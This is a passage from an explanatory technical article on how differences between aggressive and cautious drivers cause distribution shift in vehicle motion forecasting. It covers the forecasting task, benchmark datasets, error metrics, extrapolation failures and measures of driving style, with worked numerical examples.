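# Aggressive and Cautious Driving as a Source of Distribution Shift in Vehicle Motion Forecasting

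## What motion forecasters do and what driving style means

Motion forecasting predicts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. An autonomous vehicle needs these predictions because it has to choose its own path before the others act. Motion forecasters are models that learn to make these predictions from recordings of real traffic. Some drivers go faster, brake harder and follow more closely than others, and a forecaster can fail on drivers unlike those in its recordings. Researchers treat this as a case of distribution shift, a general problem in machine learning.

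A car nears a junction as the light turns yellow, and at its present speed it will arrive just as the light turns red. The driver can brake early or accelerate, so a few seconds later the car could be stopped at the line or past the junction. Zheng, Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues (2025) start from this case in *Quantifying and Modeling Driving Styles in Trajectory Forecasting* because both outcomes can follow from the same destination, the same road and the same last few seconds of driving. They hypothesize that driving style accounts for the difference.

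### The forecasting task

The car at the yellow light is the target vehicle, whose future path the forecaster has to predict. The forecaster receives the target's recent path (usually ten positions a second, often with speed and heading), a map of the lanes, and the recent paths of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Some datasets add the state of the traffic lights. *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the task as splitting a recorded scene at some time step and using everything before the split to predict the positions after it.

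One history can lead to several futures, so the output is a handful of candidate paths, each with a probability. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, write it as a weighted sum of K bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions,

p(future) = π₁N(μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(μ_K, Σ_K),

where μ is a candidate path, Σ its spread and π its probability, and the π's add up to 1. At the yellow light a good forecaster would put one candidate at the stop line and another beyond the junction.

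Nobody has to label the futures by hand, as Wilson, Qi and colleagues point out in *Argoverse 2* (2023), because the recording already shows what happened next. But this also means that the model's probabilities depend on which drivers were recorded. If 60 out of 100 of them braked in a given situation, a model that fits its data well gives braking a probability near 0.6, and it will still give 0.6 in a town where only 30 out of 100 brake.

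In a conventional autonomous vehicle, the forecast goes to the motion planner, the software that compares the vehicle's possible paths with the predicted paths of other vehicles and picks one that keeps clear of them. The planner has to work seconds ahead because a car takes time to change speed, and a sudden change can be uncomfortable or dangerous for the passengers, as Malinin, Gal and colleagues note in *Shifts* (2021).

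Suppose the autonomous vehicle is about to turn left across the path of the car at the yellow light. If the forecaster puts nearly all its probability on braking, the planner may begin the turn, and the other car will reach the vehicle mid-turn if its driver accelerates instead. If the forecaster is just as confident that the driver will accelerate, the autonomous vehicle may wait for a car that has stopped. A forecast that shows high uncertainty allows better responses. Malinin and colleagues mention driving more cautiously or asking a remote operator for help.

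How much history the forecaster gets, and how far ahead it must predict, depends on the dataset. Five of them recur in this literature:

- nuScenes, from Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, holds 1,000 hand-picked scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with a forecast horizon of six seconds.
- Argoverse 1, from Chang, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Argoverse*, holds 324,557 five-second sequences from Pittsburgh and Miami, which *Trajectory Mamba* (2025) and other work on it divide into two seconds of history and three of future.
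- Argoverse 2, from Wilson and colleagues, holds 250,000 scenes from six American cities, with five seconds of history and six of future.
- The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, holds more than 100,000 twenty-second segments from six American cities; its standard task, which *MotionLM* (2023) sets out, gives one second of history and asks for eight seconds of future as six paths with likelihoods.
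- Shifts, from Malinin and colleagues, holds 600,000 scenes with five seconds of history and five of future, and its standard division trains on Moscow and tests on other cities as well.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measures compare the true path with the closest of the K predicted paths. minADE (minimum average displacement error) is the distance between the two in metres, averaged over all time steps. minFDE (minimum final displacement error) is the distance at the last step only. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted path ends within a set distance of the true endpoint, which is two metres in Argoverse 2.

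For example, suppose a car drives straight at 10 metres per second for three seconds, and the forecaster predicts three paths along the same lane. The table gives positions in metres from the starting point.

| | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Average error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 10 | 20 | 30 | | |
| Path A, brakes | 9 | 16 | 21 | 4.67 | 9 |
| Path B, eases off | 10 | 19 | 27 | 1.33 | 3 |
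| Path C, speeds up a little | 10 | 21 | 31.5 | 0.83 | 1.5 |

Path C is the closest, so minADE is 0.83 metres, minFDE is 1.5 metres, and the case counts as a hit. Without path C, minADE rises to 1.33 metres, minFDE rises to 3 metres, and the case becomes a miss. One miss in four such cases would give a miss rate of 0.25.

Adding a predicted path can lower minADE but never raise it, regardless of the path's probability. Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE on the Waymo data kept improving as they allowed more predictions. Brier-FDE partly corrects for this by adding a penalty of (1 − p)² to minFDE, where p is the probability the model gave to the closest path. For path C, Brier-FDE would be 1.5 + 0.81 = 2.31 at a probability of 0.1 and 1.5 + 0.16 = 1.66 at a probability of 0.6.

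BANet, which won the 2022 Argoverse 2 challenge, had a minFDE of 1.36 metres over six paths and a Brier-FDE of 1.92, according to the leaderboard that Wilson and colleagues reproduce. The difference of 0.56 is the penalty, and it corresponds roughly to a probability of 0.25 on the closest path, compared with 0.17 if the probability were spread evenly over six paths. With a single path allowed, BANet's final error was 4.61 metres. So one of the six paths was usually good, but a planner could not easily have identified it from the probabilities.

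For vehicles in the Waymo validation data, a rule that continues the present velocity, and so offers one path, has an average minADE of 11.0 metres eight seconds ahead. The learned baseline of Ettinger and colleagues, which offers six paths, reduces this to 2.63 metres using only the target's own history, to 1.54 with the map added, and to 1.34 with the map, the surrounding traffic and the traffic lights. The lights account for only 0.02 metres of the last reduction, presumably because they matter in few scenes and averaging over all scenes hides their effect in those few.

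Collision rate measures whether predicted paths are compatible with the surrounding traffic. For each predicted path, Stoler and colleagues count the other road users whose true paths it runs into, counting each one once, and then average these counts. A "collision" here is an error in the forecast and does not require a real crash. The measure is a little noisy, since even the recorded paths score 0.008 on a random split of Waymo data. Forecasts from MTR, then the top model on the Waymo leaderboard, score 0.062 on the same split.

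A final error of four metres can mean that the forecast put the vehicle in the wrong lane, or in the right lane at the wrong speed. The distance measures do not distinguish between the two, which matters for driving style. Ettinger and colleagues therefore define a miss with separate sideways and lengthwise tolerances, both of which grow with the vehicle's speed and with how far ahead the forecast is. Their example of a lengthwise error is a "wrong speed profile".

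### Style, intent and road context

A speed profile is a vehicle's speed as a function of time, including how hard it accelerates and brakes. Two drivers can follow the same path along a street with very different speed profiles. On an empty street with 120 metres between two stop signs, for example, a cautious driver might accelerate and brake at 1 metre per second squared and never exceed 8 metres per second (29 km/h). An aggressive driver might accelerate and brake at 3 metres per second squared and reach 15 metres per second (54 km/h).

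| Seconds after setting off | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 15 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious driver, speed in m/s | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Aggressive driver, speed in m/s | 0 | 9 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The aggressive driver stands at the second sign after 13 seconds, the cautious one after 23. On a map the two trips look identical.

Driving style is a driver's lasting tendency in speed, acceleration and following distance, as distinct from the intended route and the road situation. It ranges from cautious to aggressive, with more aggressive drivers going faster, accelerating harder and following other vehicles more closely. Neither term implies that the driver is breaking the law.

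The definition needs its qualification about route and situation because cars also slow down for reasons other than caution. A driver may be about to turn right, which is a matter of intent, or may be stuck behind a refuse lorry, which is a matter of context. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat style as independent of both intent and context. Isolating it would require comparing drivers who want the same thing in the same situation, and the yellow light is a convenient example because it allows that comparison.

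Driving style is usually hard to infer from recorded traffic, because the recordings don't include drivers' stated destinations and no situation repeats exactly. A driver who accelerates at a yellow light may be aggressive, or may be a mild driver who is late for a train. Zheng and colleagues assume only that style stays fixed within one trajectory, which lasts seconds. Testing the stronger claim that style persists from one trip to the next requires repeated recordings of the same person. Zheng and colleagues also point out that a driver under no pressure often just goes straight, which leaves no decision to observe. Most scenes therefore contain little information about style, and there is no standard way to measure it from the rest.

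### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later used on. Machine learning developers usually assume there is no shift when they hold back part of a dataset, test the model on it, and take the score as a guide to performance on the road. Data similar to the training data are called in-distribution, and data that differ from them are called out-of-distribution. To test the effect of a shift, researchers train a model on in-distribution data and score it on out-of-distribution data.

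If x is the forecaster's input and y is the future motion, the data have a joint distribution p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), and either factor can change.

Covariate shift is a change in the input distribution p(x) while each input still leads to the same distribution of futures. For example, a model trained in a city centre might be used on a wide suburban road, where many more cars drive at 70 km/h. Cars at that speed behave as they did in the training data in the same situations, but the model had few examples of them to learn from.

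Conditional shift is a change in p(y | x), the distribution of outcomes given the input. For example, cars approach the yellow light at the same speed and from the same distance as before, but 70 percent of drivers now accelerate, compared with 30 percent in the training data. This is the harder of the two shifts for a monitoring system to detect. Unusually fast cars show up in the inputs, but conditional shift shows up only in the outcomes.

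A change in driving style usually alters both the inputs to a forecaster and what drivers do next given those inputs. Aggressive drivers have often been going faster before the moment of prediction, and at any given speed they are more likely to accelerate at a yellow light. One second of history can hardly reveal a driver's style completely. If it did, the whole change would reduce to covariate shift.

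De Vita and colleagues sort distribution shifts by source into spatial (vehicles in unexpected places), behavioural, and environmental (new weather, unseen road layouts). Driving style belongs under behaviour, though their examples of behavioural shift, erratic movements and traffic violations, are more extreme than a preference for short gaps.

### How the drivers can come to differ

The most obvious cause of differences in driving style is location. Chang and colleagues describe Pittsburgh and Miami as cities with distinct "behavioral patterns", and in the same sentence list distinct climate, architecture and infrastructure. Comparing cities is therefore a difficult way to study drivers, because the roads change along with the drivers. Boston and Singapore even drive on different sides of the road. The mix of vehicles can change too. Wilson and colleagues report that motorcycles and mopeds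 are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in Detroit.

Driving style can also vary with time. Morning commuters may drive differently from people on the same road at midnight, and may themselves drive differently on ice. Habits may also change in the years after the data is recorded. The Shifts dataset covers three seasons and three times of day, so it captures at least the daily and seasonal variation.

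The driving in a dataset also depends on how the team collects and selects its data. The nuScenes team chose districts known for dense traffic, and its recording cars averaged 16 km/h over the 15 hours of driving from which it picked scenes, which limits how much fast driving the scenes can contain. Chang and colleagues searched 1,006 hours of driving for junctions, turns, lane changes and dense traffic, and found these in 320 hours. Waymo's search criteria included high acceleration, and its test scenes favour road users who do not simply go straight at constant speed.

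Zheng and colleagues argue that the benchmarks mostly contain safe and ordinary driving, despite this selection for interesting scenes, and Stoler and colleagues likewise call most of the scenes benign. Apart from the acceleration criterion, the searches select more for what a driver is doing than for how that driver tends to do it. A left turn across traffic, for example, is an interesting manoeuvre, but most people who make one do so calmly.

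Finally, the mix of human and automated vehicles can change. Engineers set how hard an automated vehicle accelerates and what gap it keeps, and a forecaster trained on human drivers has few examples of that driving. People may also drive differently around automated vehicles. The Argoverse 1 data may already include some of this change, because the drivers shared the road with a fleet of test cars with roof-mounted sensors. There is no way to check from the recordings how they would have driven without the test cars.

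## Why a change in drivers raises prediction error

A forecasting model's error can rise when only the drivers change. Some cars will be faster than any in the training data. Others will at first move like cars in the training data, then do something that was rare there. A score that detects one of these causes can miss the other completely, so it helps to separate them.

### Speeds outside the training range

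If no car in the training data exceeded 15 metres per second (54 km/h), a forecaster given a car travelling at 25 metres per second still has to output a path. That path depends on how its neural network extrapolates beyond the speeds in the training data.

A ReLU network is built from units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that, outside the training range, the output of such a network approaches a straight line along any direction away from the origin. In their experiments, this happened almost as soon as the inputs left the training range.

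At constant speed, the distance a car covers in five seconds is proportional to its speed, so a straight line extended from lower speeds to higher ones gives the right answer. But braking distance grows with the square of speed. A driver who brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 37.5 metres to stop from 15 metres per second and 104 metres from 25. Extending the tangent to the braking-distance curve at 15 metres per second out to 25 gives 87.5 metres, so the forecast would place the stop about 17 metres too early.

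Xu and colleagues found that the training data must cover every direction of the input space, even when the true relationship is linear. This matters for aggressive drivers because they combine high speed with short gaps. If the fast cars in the recordings all had an empty lane ahead, the network has no example of that combination, even though the speed and the gap are each within the recorded range.

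The proof covers infinitely wide two-layer networks trained in infinitely small steps, although the experiments also included deeper and narrower networks. Current forecasters are more complicated. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a network with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, also diverged on both sides of its training range, even though the shape of a single unit would not suggest this.

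Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) give a rival account of extrapolation in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They trained image and text models on eight datasets and found that, as the inputs became less familiar, the outputs usually drifted towards a constant close to the best guess available without looking at the input. A forecaster that behaved this way would give the very fast car roughly the average path in its training data. If the average speed in that data was 8 metres per second, the forecast would put the car 40 metres ahead after five seconds, but at a steady 25 metres per second it would be 125 metres ahead.

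The two accounts differ most on confidence. Kang and colleagues trained models to output a spread as well as a value, and these models gave wider spreads on unfamiliar inputs, which would at least warn a planner. But *Exactness at Inference* cites Hein and colleagues for the result that ReLU networks can be arbitrarily confident far from their data.

Neither account comes from work on vehicle paths. The nearest evidence from that field is in *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which trained five copies of a forecaster on data from a junction in Tianjin and measured how far their predictions disagreed. The copies disagreed more when the target was fast or changed speed abruptly. This is mildly encouraging because disagreement could serve as a warning, but a vehicle that runs only one copy can't measure it.

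### Small differences in acceleration

A car can start at a perfectly ordinary speed and still end up far from its forecast. If the forecaster has learned the typical acceleration in its training data, and the driver's acceleration differs from it by Δa, the error along the road after t seconds is

error = ½ · Δa · t².

The table shows the result for an acceleration difference of 1 metre per second squared. In the second row, the difference lasts only two seconds, and the car then keeps its extra speed of 2 metres per second.

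| Error in metres after | 3 s | 5 s | 6 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference lasts throughout | 4.5 | 12.5 | 18 | 32 |
| Difference lasts 2 seconds | 4 | 8 | 10 | 14 |

The first row is close to a worst case at the longer horizons, since few city drivers accelerate continuously for eight seconds. But the second row is already well beyond the two-metre threshold for a miss in Argoverse 2.

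A forecaster that predicts several candidate paths can include several accelerations, which reduces the error, but the range of those accelerations still comes from the drivers in the training data.

Results from the Tianjin junction fit this mechanism. Shao and colleagues found that prediction error correlated more strongly with the target's acceleration than with its speed, and more strongly with speed than with heading changes. When they fitted a second model to predict the error from scene features, average future acceleration was the most useful feature.

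*Driving Style Recognition at First Impression for Online Trajectory Prediction* (2022) suggests how much of this error comes from ignoring style. Its predictor is based on the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula, with separate parameters for three driving styles. Choosing the style from a vehicle's recent motion reduced error over five seconds by up to 24.4 percent compared with not recognising style. That figure is the best case for one simple predictor, and a neural network may already extract some of the same information from the path.

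### Hidden style and a new mix of drivers

Conditional shift, where the same history leads to a different range of futures, can occur without any individual driver changing. The forecaster sees a history but not the driver's style, so what it learns is an average over styles:

p(future | history) = Σ p(future | history, style) · p(style | history),

where the sum runs over the styles. The last factor depends on how common each style is in the population.

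Suppose cautious drivers accelerate at a certain yellow light 10 percent of the time and aggressive drivers 70 percent. In a town where one driver in six is aggressive, 20 percent of cars accelerate, while in a town where five in six are, 60 percent do. A forecasting model trained in the first town will underestimate how often cars accelerate in the second, even though drivers of each style behave the same in both.

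A longer or more informative history helps only if it reveals a lot about style. Suppose recent speeding is three times as common among aggressive drivers as among cautious ones. Among cars that have just been speeding, 33 percent accelerate in the first town and 66 percent in the second, so the difference shrinks only from 40 points to about 34. If speeding were 50 times as common among aggressive drivers, the figures would be about 65 and 70 percent. Forecasters that treat style as a hidden cause of motion are based on this reasoning.

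Real responses to yellow lights vary in roughly this way. The *Dilemma Zone Warning System Phase I Report*, a study for Maryland's roads, sorts observed drivers into aggressive passes, normal passes, normal stops and conservative stops. It attributes the differences to the traffic environment as well as to the individual drivers. A change in how drivers respond to yellow lights can therefore have causes other than a new mix of driving styles, such as a different signal pattern.

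### Neighbours who respond differently

Even a typical target driver can become hard to predict because of the drivers around it. Forecasters learn from recordings how cars respond to one another, such as how large a gap in traffic a driver needs before pulling out of a side road. Traditional models use a single critical gap, which *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) puts at about six seconds for crossing a road and four for merging into it.

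Suppose the target is waiting to cross, and the nearest car on the main road is 60 metres away, travelling at 10 metres per second. If that car holds its speed, the gap is six seconds. If its driver accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, the car arrives after 4.8 seconds. An ordinary target driver may notice the acceleration and wait, while a forecaster trained on calmer traffic assigns most of its probability to crossing.

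The critical gap also differs between drivers. A worked example in *Generalized gap acceptance models for unsignalized intersections* (2018) assumes that faster drivers need five or six seconds and slower ones eight or nine. Only the faster drivers then accept a seven-second gap, so the share of cars that pull out equals the share of faster drivers in the population.

The gap a driver accepts when cutting in may also depend on whether the vehicle behind is automated. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) compares 706 cut-ins ahead of automated vehicles with 3,172 ahead of human-driven ones in Waymo data, and finds that the accepted gaps differ. A forecaster trained only on interactions between human drivers could therefore mispredict how people drive around an automated car.

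It is unclear how much this mechanism adds to average error. In the Tianjin data, the number, closeness and potential conflicts of surrounding road users correlated only weakly with error (coefficients between −0.2 and 0.2). But these measures describe crowding, not how aggressively nearby drivers behave, and an average over all scenes could hide a large effect in the few scenes where one driver's decision depends on another's.

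### Candidate paths that are too slow

Some forecasting models choose from a list of paths set in advance. In *CoverNet*, Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues (2019) sampled 20,000 paths from the training data and looked for a small subset that contained a close match for every sampled path. Fewer than 2,000 paths were enough to keep each match within two metres throughout a six-second forecast.

This guarantee covers only the sampled training paths. If none of those cars exceeded 15 metres per second, the longest path on the list covers about 90 metres in six seconds. A car that holds 20 metres per second covers 120 metres in that time, so even the best candidate is about 30 metres short, regardless of how probabilities are assigned to the paths.

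Phan-Minh and colleagues also built lists of candidate paths that depend on the target's present speed, by applying a set of accelerations to a simple vehicle model. This removes the error for a car that is fast but steady. However, a driver who accelerates 1 metre per second squared harder than the hardest profile on the list will still be 18 metres beyond the farthest path after six seconds. Other forecasting models adjust a set of fixed paths, so they can go beyond the list, but they learn the size of the adjustments from the drivers in the training data.

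### The yellow light in numbers

A missing path immediately affects minADE and minFDE, the distance scores for the closest candidate, but a wrong probability may not affect them at all. For example, a forecaster from the first town, where 20 percent of drivers accelerate at the yellow light, could be used in the second, where 60 percent do. It could output both paths perfectly but still assign probabilities of 0.2 to accelerating and 0.8 to braking.

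The Brier penalty is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 when the driver accelerates and (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 when the driver brakes. The expected penalty is therefore

- first town: 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16
- second town: 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.40

Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, rises from 0.50 to 1.05. The best possible forecaster for the second town would give accelerating a probability of 0.6 and have a log loss of 0.67. The excess of 0.38 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

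0.6 · ln(0.6 / 0.2) + 0.4 · ln(0.4 / 0.8) = 0.38 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

The minADE, minFDE and miss rate are all zero in both towns, so a benchmark that scores only the closest predicted path would record no change. But the forecaster gives a probability of 0.2 to an outcome that now happens most of the time, and the planner has to act on that probability before anyone knows which path is closest.

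The distance scores stay flat only because both paths are among the candidates. If acceleration was rare enough in training, a forecaster that predicts six paths might predict six slightly different ways of braking. A forecaster that predicts only one path cannot cover both outcomes. Shao and colleagues used a single-path forecaster in Tianjin, and its error was larger for vehicles that ran a yellow or red light than for those that obeyed the signal. Driving style may not account for all of the extra error, since vehicles that run a light are also likely to be moving faster than those that stop.

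Two other kinds of score would reflect the change at the yellow light. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) lists versions of minADE and minFDE that add a capped log loss, and *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes scoring the likelihood of the true path under the whole predicted distribution. Averaging over a whole benchmark can still hide the change. If one scene in fifty contains such a decision, the rise of 0.24 in the Brier penalty adds only about 0.005 to the average.

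### Separating the cost of shift from difficulty

If a forecaster trained on slow driving has a larger error on fast driving, part of the gap may be because fast driving is harder for any model to predict. For instance, a 10 percent error in predicted speed puts the predicted position off by 6 metres after six seconds if the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and by 12 metres if it is travelling at 20.

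Write E(A → B) for the error of a model trained on drivers A and tested on drivers B. Then

E(slow → fast) − E(slow → slow) = [E(slow → fast) − E(fast → fast)] + [E(fast → fast) − E(slow → slow)].

The first bracket is the error added by not training on fast drivers, and the second is the error added because fast driving is harder to predict. Separating them requires training another model of the same design on an equal amount of fast driving and testing it on the same fast test set.

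*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift in several fields, calls this the test-to-test comparison. It needs a lot of data from the test population, which is a problem for fast drivers because they are scarce in most recordings. To reduce the data needed, *WILDS* often uses a mixed-to-test comparison, which replaces part of the original training set with data from the test population and keeps the total size constant. For a model that finds wheat heads in photographs, this raised accuracy on regions missing from the original training set from 49.6 to 63.3 percent. The 13.7-point difference is a loss in accuracy caused by the shift, because both models were tested on the same photographs. It may be an underestimate, since the second model has to fit both populations at once.

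The whole gap in error can also arise because some groups are harder to predict. *WILDS* describes a model that predicts whether a pedestrian stopped by New York police has a weapon. Its accuracy differs widely between racial groups and between places. Training separate models on the groups with the worst results did not reduce these differences, which suggests that the data for those groups are noisier, rather than that shift caused the gap.

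The same confusion can easily arise with traffic data. Shao and colleagues trained and tested forecasters at each of six junctions. When a forecaster was trained and tested at the same junction, its error, averaged over a three-second forecast, was 0.39 metres in Tianjin and 0.81 metres at a faster American junction. If a Tianjin forecaster had an error of 0.81 metres at the American junction, it would seem to have failed there, even though it would be as accurate as the forecaster trained there.

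In the yellow light example, the Brier penalty rose from 0.16 to 0.40. A forecaster trained in the second town would have a penalty of 0.24 there, because a 60/40 decision is less predictable than an 80/20 one. Shift therefore accounts for 0.16 of the rise (0.40 − 0.24), and the greater difficulty of predicting drivers in the second town accounts for the other 0.08 (0.24 − 0.16).

If retraining is impossible, there is another way to divide the gap. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the two populations on the inputs that both contain. Their method splits a rise in error into three terms:

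- the new population contains more of the familiar inputs that were always hard
- the same inputs now lead to different outcomes
- the new population contains inputs that were rare or absent in training

A classifier trained to tell the two populations apart identifies the shared inputs, and the cases it cannot place confidently get the most weight. The terms suggest different remedies. Reweighting the old recordings may be enough for the first term, while a car at a speed absent from those recordings calls for new ones. Changed outcomes may also call for new recordings, or for an extra input that explains the change, which here could be an estimate of driving style.

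This diagnosis is useful but does not replace the control experiment. The inputs at the yellow light are identical in both towns, so the method would attribute the full 0.24 to changed outcomes, including the 0.08 that retraining cannot remove.

### Is the shift symmetric?

If training on cautious drivers and testing on aggressive ones raises error, the reverse may too, depending on what one measures. The yellow light is an example.

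| | Trained at 20% accelerating, used at 60% | Trained at 60%, used at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty, training town | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Brier penalty, new town | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Rise | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Part due to shift | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Part due to difficulty | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Excess log loss, in nats | 0.38 | 0.33 |

The part of the Brier penalty due to shift is the same in both directions, but the raw rise is three times as large when the shift is toward the aggressive town. A study that reported only the raw rise would therefore find a strong asymmetry. Log loss is slightly asymmetric even after the correction, and much more so when the behaviour was rare in training. If 1 percent accelerate in one town and 60 percent in the other, the excess log loss is 2.09 nats for the forecaster trained in the first town and 0.86 nats for the one trained in the second.

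The forecast position is off by ½ · Δa · t² whether a driver accelerates more or less than the forecaster predicts. If the driver accelerates less, the forecast is too far ahead. That can be dangerous too, for example if the autonomous vehicle is following a cautious driver who slows down earlier than predicted.

Speed range and candidate paths are both reasons to prefer training on aggressive drivers. Those drivers still stop at red lights and set off from rest, so their recordings contain plenty of slow driving, whereas recordings of cautious drivers contain little or no fast driving. But aggressive drivers rarely creep along an empty road or leave a very long gap at moderate speed. By Xu and colleagues' argument, a forecaster trained on aggressive drivers could fail on these combinations of speed and gap even though it has seen every speed and every gap separately.

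The six junctions offer some evidence that prediction error rises when a forecaster is moved to slower traffic. On the Tianjin test data, where many road users were standing still or nearly so, a single forecaster trained on data from that junction had an average error of 0.405 metres. Forecasters trained at the other five junctions, at least three of which had faster traffic, had errors 95 to 265 percent higher. All were tested on the same data, so the difference cannot be explained by harder test data.

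The Tianjin forecasters were also among the best at the other junctions, although they would be expected to do poorly there if slow training data were the main handicap. Shao and colleagues suggest that the reason may be the larger and more varied Tianjin dataset. The junctions also differ in layout, signals and country, so any effect of driving style is mixed with the effects of these differences.

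## Measuring driving style in recorded traffic

Shao and colleagues could not separate the effect of driving style from that of layout and signals at their six junctions. Doing so requires a measure of style, but a traffic recording contains little more than each car's position over time. Researchers therefore compute features of each car's path, such as average speed or hardest braking, and use them to infer its driving style. Some fit a scale to people's opinions of how a car drives, some use an algorithm to sort the paths into groups, and others fit the parameters of a driver model to each car.

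### Features of a path

Most studies choose from the same short list of features, and each feature also depends on things other than style.

| Feature | Meaning | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and maximum speed | | Wide or empty roads raise both |
| Speed variance | How much the speed fluctuates | Stop-and-go traffic raises it for everyone |
| Acceleration and braking | Change in speed per second | A red light or a pedestrian can force hard braking |
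| Jerk | Change in acceleration per second | Small errors in recorded positions inflate it |
| Time headway | Gap to the vehicle ahead divided by own speed | Dense traffic shortens it, and it needs a vehicle ahead |
| Relative speed | Own speed compared with that of nearby cars | It needs nearby cars |

Jerk is especially sensitive to position errors because computing it from positions means taking differences three times. If positions are recorded ten times a second, each with an independent error of 1 centimetre, the typical error in jerk is about 45 metres per second cubed. A driver who goes from coasting to accelerating at 3 metres per second squared within one second produces a jerk of only 3 metres per second cubed. The path therefore has to be smoothed first, which also removes some of the real jerk.

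Researchers also disagree about which features indicate aggression. *Identifying Driver Behaviors using Trajectory Features for Vehicle Navigation* (Cheung, Bera and colleagues, 2018) cites one study that found jerk across the lane more informative than jerk along it, and another that found braking much less informative than use of the throttle, which an outside observer cannot see.

### Separating speed from context

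Speed is the easiest feature to measure, but on its own it says more about the road than about the driver. Consider three cars:

| | Speed limit | Surrounding traffic | This car | Speed ÷ limit | Speed ÷ traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential street | 30 km/h | 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Free-flowing motorway | 110 km/h | 110 km/h | 95 km/h | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Motorway in a jam | 110 km/h | 20 km/h | 30 km/h | 0.27 | 1.5 |

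The cautious motorway driver looks the most aggressive when drivers are compared by raw speed. Dividing each driver's speed by the speed limit corrects this, but it makes the third driver look extremely cautious, even though that driver is moving through a jam at one and a half times the speed of everyone else. Dividing by the speed of surrounding traffic gives a sensible measure for all three.

Speed relative to surrounding traffic is better than speed relative to the limit for comparing drivers on one road, but it can't detect a difference between whole populations. If everyone in one city drives 20 percent faster than everyone in another on the same kind of road, the average ratio to surrounding traffic is 1 in both, so this feature misses a shift that would affect a forecaster moved between them. Speed relative to the limit would show the difference, provided that the map includes speed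 limits and congestion is similar in both cities.

A more thorough correction would predict each car's speed from the speed limit, road curvature, traffic density and the gap ahead, and treat the difference between its actual and predicted speeds as style. But that difference would also reflect anything missing from the recording, such as whether the driver was looking for an address.

### A scale fitted to human ratings

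Cheung and colleagues based their scale, the Trajectory to Driver Behavior Mapping (TDBM), on viewers' impressions of a car. They took 45 minutes of recorded traffic from a 500-metre stretch of the I-80 freeway in California and rendered it as video with one car in red. A hundred participants rated, from one to seven, how far they agreed with each of six descriptions of the red car's driving: aggressive, reckless, threatening, careful, cautious and timid.

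The next step was to find features that predict the ratings. Cheung and colleagues started with ten and used Lasso, a form of regression that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The plain speed differences to the cars in front, behind and on each side did poorly. A combined measure did better:

v_nei = ∫ Σ max(0, (v − vₙ) / dₙ) dt,

where v is the car's speed, vₙ the speed of neighbour n and dₙ the distance between them. Passing a car 20 metres away at 5 metres per second more than its speed adds 0.25 for every second, while the same speed difference at 100 metres adds 0.05. Being slower than a neighbour adds nothing, because Cheung and colleagues did not want to assume that a slow driver is a gentle one. But since the measure is a sum over neighbours and over time, it also grows with the density of traffic and the length of the recording.

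The final map uses five features: drifting within the lane, v_nei, the gap to the car ahead, average speed and jerk across the lane. Cheung and colleagues rescaled each using its 5th and 95th percentiles. Each of the six scores is then a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The score for "aggressive", for example, is

1.63 · drift + 4.04 · v_nei − 0.46 · gap − 0.82 · speed + 0.88 · jerk − 2.58.

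The weight on average speed is negative. Among cars that are equally fast relative to their neighbours, a higher average speed makes a car seem less aggressive, presumably because it indicates a clear road. The weight on v_nei is about five times as large.

The table applies the published weights to three hypothetical cars, with each measure on a scale where 0 is the 5th percentile and 1 is the 95th. The first two cars have drift, speed and jerk values of 0.5.

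| Score | Much faster than neighbours, short gap | Not faster than neighbours, long gap | All features at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 2.31 | −2.20 | −2.58 |
| Reckless | 2.16 | −1.37 | −1.67 |
| Threatening | 2.41 | −2.25 | −1.99 |
| Careful | −2.54 | 1.70 | 1.39 |
| Cautious | −2.49 | 1.55 | 1.27 |
| Timid | −2.66 | 1.28 | 0.61 |

The map clearly separates the two cars, whose scores differ by about four points, but hardly separates "threatening" from "aggressive". When Cheung and colleagues predicted ratings that they had left out of the fit, the mean error was below one point for every adjective. That is accurate enough to tell the cars apart, but probably not to rank adjectives a tenth of a point apart.

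A principal component analysis, which looks for the directions along which the ratings vary most, found that one direction accounted for 73 percent of the variation, with the three hostile adjectives at one end and the three mild ones at the other. A car's position along this direction also matched how much attention participants said they would give it. This supports a single scale from cautious to aggressive, at least as judged by people watching a freeway with no junctions, pedestrians or traffic lights.

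### Six classes on four datasets

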